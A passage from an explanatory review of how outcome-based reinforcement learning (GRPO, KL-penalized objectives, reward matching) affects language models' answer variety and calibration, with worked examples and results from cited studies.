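3. Each reply gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the standard deviation. A right reply gets (1 − 0.8)/0.4 = 0.5, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.8)/0.4 = −2.
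4. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

PPO trains a second network to estimate how well the model should do on a question. GRPO instead uses the mean score of a group of replies to that question. If all ten replies are right, or all ten are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If only one of the ten is right, its advantage is 3, so training strongly reinforces a rare success.

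A limit keeps any single update small. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, write the quantity to maximize for each reply as

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where A is the advantage and ρ is the reply's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. With ε = 0.2, training gains nothing more from a right reply once it has become 20% more likely, or from a wrong one once it has become 20% less likely. The full objective also includes a KL penalty with weight β, although some developers leave it out.

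Replies of 2 and 3 get the same advantage, but the group contains more replies of 2. If the model kept one score per answer, the five replies of 2 would together raise the score for 2 by 2.5 units, and the three replies of 3 would raise the score for 3 by 1.5.

### What the ideal policy looks like

Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With rewards of 0 and 1, this factor is e^(1/β) for every right answer and 1 for every wrong answer. The odds of being right therefore grow by a factor of e^(1/β), while the probabilities of answers 2 and 3 stay in the ratio 5 to 3.

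| Policy | Answers 2 | Answers 3 | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Best policy at β = 1 | 57.2% | 34.3% | 8.4% |
| Best policy at β = 0.5 | 60.5% | 36.3% | 3.3% |
| Best policy at β = 0.2 | 62.4% | 37.4% | 0.2% |
| Limit as β approaches 0 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |

Dymetman calls the limit the filtered model, because it gives the same answers as sampling from the starting model and discarding the wrong ones. It has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model of all the policies that are never wrong. The filtered model maximizes reward, since no policy earns more, but it still gives the right answers in the same relative proportions as the starting model.

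The same β can lead to very different accuracies, depending on how accurate the model was before training. To be right 90% of the time, a model that starts at 10% needs a β of about 0.23, while one that starts at 50% needs about 0.46. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing a target accuracy and calculating β from it.

With no penalty, every policy that is never wrong earns the maximum reward of 1, whether it always answers 2, always answers 3 or mixes the two. Plain reward maximization targets a single reply only when that reply is strictly best, so Li and colleagues' argument that collapse is its intended result does not apply to ties. Their target gives each reply a probability proportional to e^(r/α), with α shrinking to zero. If 2 and 3 earn the same reward, the limit is an even split between them.

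### Why training can miss the ideal policy

The penalty only weakly favours keeping both right answers. The KL divergence from the starting model is −ln 0.8, or 0.22, for the filtered model and −ln 0.5, or 0.69, for a model that always answers 2. At β = 0.001, the penalty is only 0.00047 units of reward larger for the model that always answers 2. That model would score higher on the objective if it were even 0.05 percentage points more accurate.

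A policy that mostly gives one right answer may well be more accurate, because it is easier to learn. A model can repeat one right answer just by making each of that answer's tokens likely, but to reproduce the filtered model it has to get the proportions right at every point where right answers diverge, while giving wrong answers no probability. Dymetman argues that language models often cannot represent the filtered model exactly, and that a small β then pushes them toward a few right answers.

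In a toy experiment that illustrates this, the model writes three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and the result is right if the first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are right, and the starting model produces one of them about 35% of the time. The trained model has access only to the previous symbol, so it has no direct record of the first symbol when it writes the last.

| β | Most common sequences after training |
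|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over about 18 others |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 000 (99.3%) |

The narrowing at β = 0.2 happens because the model sees only the previous symbol. If such a model is always right, it can produce at most three different sequences, for example by copying its first symbol twice. Dymetman points out that the same model could get much closer to the filtered model, but the version with the smallest KL divergence from it is right only 39% of the time, which few people would accept in exchange for variety.

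The limited view can't explain the last step, from three sequences to one. A model that copies its first symbol twice is just as accurate as one that always writes 000 and stays closer to the starting model, so it scores higher under the penalized objective at every β. Training failed to find it. Dymetman reports a similar failure in a model that could represent the filtered model exactly. At small β, it still collapsed when training began from the starting model, but it collapsed much less when training began from a solution found at a larger β. The path that training takes can evidently produce collapse that the objective doesn't favour.

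### Does maximizing reward force collapse?

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue that mode collapse is inevitable whenever training maximizes expected reward, regardless of the algorithm or how well the model explores.

Their theorem describes a model that has one score per answer, turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, and moves the scores in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. For two answers with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the logarithm of p₁/p₂ changes at the rate

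p₁a₁ − p₂a₂,

where a is an answer's reward minus the current average reward. In the running example the average is 0.8, so both right answers have a = 0.2. The rate is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04 per unit of time. The more common right answer pulls ahead although the two earn the same reward, because the model practises it more often.

The ratio would grow exponentially, as Sinha and colleagues conclude, only if the rate stayed constant. With two right answers and one wrong one, the rate equals (p₁ − p₂) × p₃, where p₃ is the probability of the wrong answer. As the model stops making mistakes, the average reward approaches 1, both advantages shrink, and the drift fades. Solving the equations numerically gives the following results.

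| Time | Wrong answers | Ratio of 2 to 3 | Ratio if the drift had stayed at 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 32 | 2% | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 300 | 0.2% | 7.0 | About 270,000 |

The ratio has no upper limit, so the model eventually collapses, but more and more slowly. A model that stops training at 98% accuracy would still answer 3 about a quarter of the time. GRPO's division by the standard deviation speeds up all the scores equally, so training is faster but the ratio at a given accuracy is the same.

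If every answer were right, every advantage would be zero and the ratio would not change. Sinha and colleagues write that the more likely outcome gets a larger update even when rewards are equal, but this requires at least one other outcome with a lower reward to bring the average reward down.

The result also depends on the algorithm. A natural-gradient update measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the scores. Each score then changes at the rate a, regardless of how common the answer is. The scores of both right answers rise at 0.2, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at 5 to 3 while the wrong answer disappears, and the model ends up matching the filtered model. This update still maximizes expected reward, so that objective doesn't force the collapse. The theorem is correct for ordinary gradient steps on softmax scores, which is a narrower result than the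 paper's title claims.

A KL penalty also changes the result. With any fixed β above zero, the single best policy keeps the reference policy's ratio, whereas Sinha and colleagues treat the penalty as merely opposing collapse.

Neither calculation fits real language models exactly, because they share parameters across answers and questions and learn from small random groups of replies. If a model answers 3 only 2% of the time, a group of 16 replies has a 72% chance of containing no 3, in which case training on that group does nothing directly to preserve that answer. Chance can therefore also cause collapse, as it does for a reward-only learner with two equally good buttons.

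### Measured collapse

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a test in which the program that checks an answer also identifies which solution it is. The test, ModeBench, covers five kinds of problem, including colouring a graph, writing Python code and reaching a target number by arithmetic. In some, different solutions are different final answers. In others, they are different routes to the same answer.

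The main measure is the chance that two right replies to the same question use different solutions. It would be 47% for the filtered model in the running example, 37.5% at a ratio of 3 to 1 and 22% at 7 to 1. The measure covers only right replies, so removing mistakes doesn't count as lost variety.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms on each of five kinds of problem. Correct answers became less varied in 14 of the 15 combinations. The largest change was in Python, where the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 afterwards. These solutions all earn the same reward, so the loss of variety is collapse rather than maximizing.

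d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven commercial and large open models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. On the three easiest levels, these answered 99.1% of questions correctly, but two right replies used different solutions only 23% of the time. The most varied small model, with fewer than 2 billion parameters, reached 57%, although it answered only 27% of its questions. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured 128 graphs eight times each without an error and produced an average of 1.16 different colourings per graph. Even 512 replies per Python problem yielded less than 2% of the known solutions.

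The results for large models don't show that outcome-based training caused the concentration, because the researchers had no earlier versions of the models to compare. In Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning and DPO removed most of the variety in replies, and that outcome-based training then changed it by no more than 5% of the base model's level. They measured differences in meaning on other tasks, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But a finished model with little variety may have lost it well before outcome-based training.

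In the experiments of d'Aliberti and colleagues, a stronger KL penalty preserved more variety but led to fewer solved problems. The formula predicts this trade-off, because a larger β keeps more of the starting model's wrong answers along with its right ones.

### New ability or sharper choices?

A model that is right more often after training may have learned something new, or it may be choosing better among answers it could already give. Dymetman cites several teams, including Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that training improved accuracy on a single attempt but reduced the chance of at least one success in many attempts, sometimes to below the base model's level. On the sceptical reading, training mainly makes the model favour correct answers that the base model could already give.

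Sharpening needs no training or answer checking, only a low temperature applied to complete answers instead of single tokens. At a temperature of 0.25, a split of 50% for 2, 30% for 3 and 20% for a wrong answer becomes 87%, 11% and 2%. Accuracy rises from 80% to 98%, and the more likely right answer becomes even more likely relative to the other. This looks very much like the effect of outcome-based training.

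Sharpening, which makes likely answers even more likely, can lower accuracy when the base model's most likely answer is wrong. If the wrong answer starts at 50% and the right ones at 30% and 20%, sharpening can cut accuracy from 50% to 13%. Training with a checker raises accuracy on such a question, provided that right answers appear among the sampled ones. Questions where the base model usually gives the same wrong answer are therefore the most informative test of the sceptical view that training only sharpens the base model's answers.

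The formula for the ideal policy supports part of the sceptical reading, since it can't introduce an answer that the starting model never gives. But at β = 0.1, a model that is right once in 10,000 tries would become right 69% of the time. A user could reasonably call that a new ability, since getting a right answer from the starting model would have taken thousands of attempts and a way to check them. Training may not reach that rate, because a group of 16 replies from the starting model would include a right one less than 0.2% of the time.

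The formula also implies that the ideal policy never does worse than the base model when both get many attempts, because it raises the probability of every right answer. If a trained model does worse, training has departed from the ideal. A likely cause is that a method that works on most training questions crowds out one that a harder question needs. Collapse among the right answers to one question can't be the direct cause, because success on that question depends only on how often the model is right.

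Coverage doesn't always fall. In *FlowRL*'s coding experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 49.5% of problems at least once in 16 attempts before this training and 52.3% after GRPO. The model wasn't a base model before GRPO, because it had already learned to reason from a stronger one. Also, 16 attempts may be too few to show the reversal that Yue and colleagues reported.

The claim that training mostly moves probability among answers the model could already give fits the mathematics well. But the improvement could still be large, and sharpening alone might not produce it.

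### Rewarding the rarer right answer

If collapse happens because common answers get more practice, inverse probability scaling could cancel that advantage. This method, proposed by Sinha and colleagues, divides each answer's reward by its current probability. In the running example, the reward would be 1/0.5 = 2 for an answer of 2, 1/0.3 = 3.33 for an answer of 3, and still 0 for a wrong answer. The logarithm of the ratio of 2's probability to 3's then falls by 0.4 per unit of time, so 3's probability catches up. Training settles when each answer's probability is proportional to its original reward, which is 50% for each right answer and 0% for the wrong one.

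This target gives equally good answers equal probability, as does the remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues proposed. The filtered model instead keeps the starting model's 5 to 3 ratio.

The method estimates an answer's probability from its share of the group. Sinha and colleagues tested it on Google's Gemma 3 4B with problems for which they could list every right answer. The table shows what share of those answers appeared in repeated samples.

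| Training | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Logical expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

The gains are large, but they depend on the settings. On causal graphs, the researchers tried 15 combinations of group size and a minimum value for the estimated probability. The 43.9% result was among the best, and the worst combination recovered 17.6%, still slightly more than plain GRPO. The method also needs a way to tell when two replies are the same answer, which is easy for a graph but hard for an essay or a long proof.

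d'Aliberti and colleagues have a different remedy. They store one example of each right solution that the model finds and keep training on the stored examples with log loss, giving each solution equal weight. A solution found once then gets as much replay as one found a hundred times. In a model with half a billion parameters, adding this to an algorithm called MaxRL gave 1.9 times as many effective solutions as a GRPO variant did, and raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by 90%.

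Some of that improvement may come from the extra practice on right answers. To separate the effect of practice from that of equal weighting, the researchers also replayed solutions in proportion to how often the model had found them. Equal weighting produced more variety but no overall difference in accuracy, so it doesn't explain the higher success rate. Replay can't preserve a solution that the model never found.

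### Training toward a distribution

*FlowRL* and *GFlowRL* match rewards instead of maximizing them. Both use an approach from GFlowNets that penalizes the squared difference between two quantities. The first is the logarithm of the ratio of a reply's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy. The second is the reply's reward times a weight, minus a normalizing term that makes the probabilities sum to one.

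When the gap is zero for every reply, the policy is proportional to the reference policy times the exponential of the weighted reward. The KL-penalized optimum has the same form, with 1/β in place of the reward weight. With rewards of 0 and 1, reward matching and penalized GRPO therefore have the same kind of ideal policy, but training approaches it differently in each.

Both methods also divide a reply's log-probability by its number of tokens to keep training stable. For replies of equal length, this has the same effect as multiplying the reward weight by that length. With thousand-token replies, the target distribution gives wrong answers almost no probability, so matching it means keeping the right answers in the same proportions as in the reference policy.

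The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 23.0% | 74.5% | 81.3% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 75.8% | 82.4% |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | Failed to converge | Failed to converge |
| GFlowRL | 40.9% | 78.3% | 83.4% |

*FlowRL* also reports 48.4% accuracy for a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 38.3% for GRPO and 43.3% for PPO. These gains are real, but it is doubtful that reward matching produced them. FlowRL trains a small network to estimate the normalizing term, which the model needs in order to match the target. *GFlowRL* reports that when that network's output was replaced with random noise, average accuracy on the 7-billion-parameter model was 36.2%, no worse than before.

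GFlowRL estimates the term from the group of replies instead, which avoids the unstable updates that made FlowRL fail on the larger models. It also stabilizes training by limiting the influence of replies with unusually large gaps. Without that limit, GFlowRL's accuracy on the smallest model fell from 40.9% to 37.0%, so nearly half of its lead over GRPO there depends on the limit.

The evidence on variety is weaker. A language model rated how different the replies to competition problems were on a scale from 1 to 5. GRPO's replies scored 1.2, FlowRL's 2.6 and GFlowRL's 3.9. But the ratings covered all replies, and the 7-billion-parameter models were wrong more than 80% of the time on these problems, which means much of the variety could be among wrong answers. When Sinha and colleagues counted distinct right answers, FlowRL did no better than GRPO on two of the three tasks and only slightly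 better on the third.

Li and colleagues add a milder term to GRPO that pulls the model's relative preferences among the replies in a group toward the exponentials of their rewards. They tested it on problems such as finding short routes, where many solutions are valid but some are better. Average solution quality, relative to a strong conventional solver, rose from 40.1% to 43.9% on text problems and from 38.4% to 43.1% on problems with images. Variety helps even a maximizer here, because a model that settles on the first valid route will not find a shorter one.

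### Mathematical training and risky choices

Training for mathematics may also affect how a model chooses between gambles. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 language models and 360 people choices based on three pairs of gambles. They varied the order of the options, whether the amounts were gains or losses, and whether they gave the model the odds or a list of past payoffs. They compared the choices with those of a maximizer, which always takes the option with the higher average payoff.

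The models fell into two groups. Leading reasoning models' choices correlated with the maximizer's at 0.86 to 1, while leading conversational models' choices correlated at less than 0.5. The conversational models were also much more sensitive to the order of the options and to whether the amounts were gains or losses. People's choices correlated with the maximizer's at only 0.14, probably because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend not to choose the option with the highest average payoff.

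Comparisons of related open models suggest that mathematical training makes the difference. Ge and colleagues fitted a model of choice that rates decisiveness from near 0, for random choice, to a maximum of 1,000. When the odds and possible gains were stated, decisiveness was 57 for the general-purpose version of Qwen2.5-7B and 1,000 for the mathematical version. But when the mathematical version had to work from a list of past payoffs, its decisiveness fell to 7. It had apparently become good at calculating with stated odds, but much less good at using past payoffs. The reasoning version of the larger Qwen3-30B stayed above 500 in both formats.

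These comparisons don't show that rewarding right answers made the models maximize. Ge and colleagues also tested open models after each stage of post-training and found no systematic effect of either DPO or outcome-based reinforcement learning. They suspect the difference comes from supervised fine-tuning, the first of those stages. If so, the reasoning models may have learned to maximize by imitating worked solutions that calculate each option's average payoff and choose the option with the larger one.

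## What happens to calibration?

Training that makes a model more decisive can make it right more often while its probabilities become less informative. Suppose a model answers two-option questions, and its favoured answer is right 70% of the time. If it gives that answer a probability of 0.70, it is calibrated, but sampling from its probabilities gets only 58% of the questions right, the same score as a matcher in the button game. If it gives the favoured answer 0.99, sampling gets almost 70% right, but the model overstates that answer's chance of being right by 29 percentage points.

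The usual measure of this gap is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, typically ten, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The model that gives 0.70 has an ECE of 0, and the model that gives 0.99 has an ECE of 0.29.

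A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. Suppose the favoured answer is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 50% of the time on an equal number of hard ones, so the 70% is an average of the two. The table compares three models that favour the same answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better.

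| Confidence on easy questions | Confidence on hard questions | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

All three models are right 70% of the time if they always give their highest-probability answer. But only the first model's confidence helps a user decide which questions to pass to an expert.

### Three ways to read a model's confidence

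Researchers measure a model's confidence by the probabilities of the answer's tokens, by how often repeated replies agree, or by how sure the model says it is, in numbers or words. These measures can differ widely. Suppose a reasoning model gives the same answer in seven of ten conversations. Each time, the answer's tokens have a probability near 1 because the model has already reached the answer in its reasoning, and the model writes that it is 95% sure. Its confidence is about 100%, 70% or 95%, depending on the measure.

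In an early comparison of token probabilities, OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities for the options in a multiple-choice test, before post-training, closely matched how often those options were right. After post-training, the match was much worse. Conjecture doubted that RLHF causes more collapse than supervised fine-tuning, but accepted this result as a case of RLHF models having less varied outputs. The comparison covered all of GPT-4's post-training at once, so it couldn't show which stage made the match worse.

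*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat format, the markers that distinguish the user's text from the model's. It tested six open models on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Each model answered as a base model, as a tuned model without the chat format, and as a tuned model with it.

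| Model | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: tuned | Accuracy: tuned, chat | ECE: base | ECE: tuned | ECE: tuned, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 68.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 78.6% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 57.0% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
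| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Every model became more accurate and less calibrated. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and ECE by 0.131, and the chat format added another 1.1 points and 0.027. With the chat format, Gemma 3 4B was wrong on 41.9% of questions and had an ECE of 0.421, so it must have been almost certain of nearly every answer. (The paper describes scoring all four options, but that method could not produce a Brier score as high as Gemma's 0.416, so the figures appear to cover only the favoured answer.)

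Agreement across repeated replies also becomes a less reliable sign that an answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues found that preference training and reinforcement learning broke the good calibration that base models show on short answers. Supervised fine-tuning alone largely preserved it, as expected of a method that still uses log loss.

A chat model's stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than the agreement among its repeated answers. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and other chat models of the time on three sets of factual questions. On trivia, GPT-4's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for agreement among ten replies. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.350 and agreement had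 0.445. Asking GPT-4 for four guesses, each with a probability, lowered the ECE of its stated confidence on TruthfulQA to 0.198. Claude 1's stated confidence was less well calibrated, and on science questions it was worse than agreement.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated confidence was much worse calibrated in the newer models they tested. The average ECE of stated percentages was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned ones in the chat format. But Tian and colleagues scored the confidence a model gave to its chosen answer, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of the four options in turn, three of which were wrong. A model that gave 100% for every option would have an ECE of 0.75 on their test.

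### Confidence in its own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model reports higher confidence in an answer when the conversation presents it as the model's own. They placed the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's turn, then asked the model how likely it was to be right. On average, the six models' confidence was 16 to 27 points higher for answers presented as their own, depending on how the researchers asked, and their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.10 to 0.26 higher. GPT-5.2's confidence was 8 to 22 points higher.

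The researchers suggest that the model treats the fact that it gave an answer as evidence that the answer is right. This would be reasonable in ordinary use. If a model is right on 73% of questions, an option it chose has a 73% chance of being right, while one picked at random has a 25% chance. The multiple-choice test attributed every option to the model, including ones it would have rejected, so it probably exaggerates the problem. But the effect also appeared on mathematics problems and other questions without listed options.

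Presenting the model's answer as the user's is therefore a simple way to get a more cautious estimate. It doesn't undo the damage to token probabilities. Most of that damage remained when the researchers removed the chat format.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward leaves out doubt

Outcome-based reinforcement learning usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a 60% chance of being right therefore earns 0.6 on average whether it says it is 60% sure or 99% sure. Admitting ignorance earns 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns more on average. The reward is the same for accurate and overstated confidence, so it doesn't train the model to tell them apart.

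A proper scoring rule supplies one. This is a way of scoring a stated probability that gives the best average score to the true probability. Log loss is one such rule, and the Brier score is another. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write an answer and a confidence q, and subtracted the Brier score from the usual reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

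p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the slope of the expected reward in q is 2(p − q), so the best confidence to state is q = p. The expected reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The ideal model therefore maximizes when choosing an answer, and its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

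Neither the Brier score alone nor a log score in its place would do this. The table shows the expected reward when the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right and its second-best has a 30% chance.

| Reply | Right or wrong only | Brier term only | Both | Right or wrong plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer, "99% sure" | 0.60 | −0.39 | 0.21 | −1.25 |
| Best answer, "60% sure" | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
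| Second-best answer, "30% sure" | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| Deliberately wrong answer, "0% sure" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the reward is only the Brier term, a model earns the most by giving an answer it knows is wrong and saying that it is wrong. The same is true when the log score is added to the usual reward and the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues proved that their guarantee extends to other proper scoring rules with bounded penalties. This excludes the log score because its penalties have no limit.

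Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the needed paragraphs so that the model would often be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets.

| Model | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
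| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary training lowered ECE on similar questions from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because the model was right more often. The trained model's ECE and Brier score both equalled its 37% error rate, as they would if it said "100%" every time. On the other datasets, both equalled its 46% error rate. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

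The Brier term made the stated confidence informative while reducing accuracy only slightly. Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than the accompanying written discussion of uncertainty. Without that discussion, the model trained with the Brier term still had an ECE of only 0.09, while adding a discussion to the ordinarily trained model lowered its ECE only to 0.34. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, the two rewards led to nearly the same accuracy, but ECE was 0.10 with the Brier term and 0.26 without it. The Brier-trained model's ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still high, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

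### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Improving calibration need not reduce accuracy in principle, because a model can lower its stated confidence without changing its answer. But Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that during training, the updates that raise accuracy conflict with those that reduce calibration error. This is compatible with the theorem of Damani and colleagues, which describes the best policy, not how training reaches it. Ma and colleagues separated the two objectives and matched GRPO's accuracy with much less overconfidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that badly designed rewards do reduce accuracy, mainly on harder questions, where a model has the most to gain from choosing an answer that is almost certainly wrong and reporting low confidence in it.

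A model's stated confidence can also collapse to a single figure. If the model almost always gives "95%", a group of sampled replies rarely contains any other figure for training to reinforce. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this with supervised training that spreads out the model's stated confidence before reinforcement learning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) measures confidence by the relative probability of two reserved tokens instead of a stated figure, and trains that probability directly. It reports better accuracy and calibration than rival methods on mathematics and code.

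Training with a proper scoring rule can still produce miscalibrated forecasts if the algorithm distorts the reward. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to forecast chance events, using the log score as the reward. PPO and a related algorithm, RLOO, produced well-calibrated forecasts, but GRPO produced highly overconfident ones because it divides each reward by the group's standard deviation.

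Suppose, for example, that an event happens 70% of the time and all the forecasts in a group are close to q. Raising q slightly gains reward at a rate of 1/q if the event happens and loses it at a rate of 1/(1 − q) if it doesn't. On average these balance at q = 0.7, which is matching. But the spread of rewards within the group is proportional to the same rates, so dividing by it, as GRPO does, makes every update about the same size. The forecast then moves up 70% of the time and down 30% of the time, so it keeps rising toward 1, which is maximizing. Damani and colleagues got good calibration with a modified GRPO, so the problem is avoidable.

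### Can a higher temperature repair the damage?

Developers can improve a model's calibration with much less computation than retraining would take. They can take questions with known answers, find the temperature at which the model's probabilities best fit the results, and use it to correct later probabilities. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of an RLHF model on three tests. This suggests that post-training sharpens the probabilities without removing the information about uncertainty.

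Temperature scaling can restore calibration if training raised the odds on every question to the same power. Suppose a calibrated model gives its favoured answer 80% on half of a set of two-option questions and 60% on the other half. If training cubes the odds, the probabilities become 98% and 77%, and a temperature of 3 restores both. But if training raises both to 99%, every temperature gives the two kinds of question the same confidence. The best available correction is then 70% for both, which brings the expected calibration error (ECE) to zero but doesn't show which answers are more doubtful. Rescaling also never changes the order of the options, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, so it can't correct a wrong answer.

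*Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini gave a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. Temperature scaling doesn't change a recorded probability of 1. The paper's more elaborate correction reduced GPT-4o's expected calibration error on MMLU to 4.8%, but no correction based only on the recorded confidence can rank questions with the same confidence.

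A temperature that suits one kind of question may also be wrong for another. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) fitted temperatures for four preference-trained models on questions from three datasets, then tested them on other questions from those datasets and on a new dataset.

| Model | ECE on familiar datasets, before and after | ECE on a new dataset, before and after |
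|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu version) | 0.195 → 0.113 | 0.121 → 0.068 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 → 0.060 | 0.085 → 0.022 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 → 0.067 | 0.133 → 0.116 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 → 0.080 | 0.132 → 0.099 |

Rescaling reduced calibration error every time, but on the new dataset it removed 74% of the error for Vicuna and only 12% for OLMo 2. Xiao and colleagues got better results in most cases by fine-tuning the models on correct answers with log loss, which reduced OLMo 2's ECE to 0.054 on familiar datasets and 0.023 on the new one. Accuracy also rose slightly.

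For reasoning models, how well rescaling works depends on whether the probability of the final answer still carries information after the reasoning. In the ordinarily trained models of Damani and colleagues, these probabilities were badly overconfident on both the paragraph questions and mathematics. On the paragraph questions, a right answer had a higher probability than a wrong one 72% of the time, so the probabilities still held information that rescaling could use. On mathematics the figure was 52%, barely better than chance, and no temperature can improve it.

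Correcting a confidence score is also different from sampling at a higher temperature. In the opening example, a temperature of about 5.4 turns 0.99 into 0.70. If the developer uses the corrected figure only as a confidence score and the system still gives its favoured answer, accuracy stays at 70%. Sampling answers at that temperature would cut it to 58%.

A higher temperature also doesn't make a model's wording more cautious. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models still preferred expressions of certainty to expressions of doubt at the maximum temperature. A reward model used in preference training may help explain this, since it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

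## What happens to the variety of answers?

A model that always gives the same good answer works well for someone who asks once, but it is less useful to someone who asks many times and needs different replies, for example to retry a hard problem, simulate a survey or collect ideas.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose model A has a 90% chance of solving each problem in 60% of a set and never solves the rest, while model B has a 30% chance of solving each problem in the whole set. If a program can check answers, one correct answer per problem is enough. After n independent attempts at each problem, the expected fraction solved is 0.6 × (1 − 0.1ⁿ) for A and 1 − 0.7ⁿ for B.

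| Attempts per problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 30% |
| 2 | 59.4% | 51% |
| 3 | 59.9% | 65.7% |
| 10 | 60% | 97.2% |
| 100 | 60% | Almost 100% |

A scores well ahead of B on a test with one attempt per problem, but B overtakes it on the third attempt. B's advantage depends on the checker. A user without one might take B's most common answer, which would be wrong if B gives the same wrong answer on the other 70% of attempts.

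Preference training could push a model toward A's profile. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) imagine a geometry problem that can be solved only with coordinates, although 60% of the solutions people prefer use classical proofs and 40% use coordinates. If the reference policy uses both methods equally often and β = 0.1, the optimal policy under preference training tries coordinates 1.7% of the time. In ten attempts, it has a 16% chance of trying coordinates at least once, compared with 99% for a model that keeps the 60/40 split.

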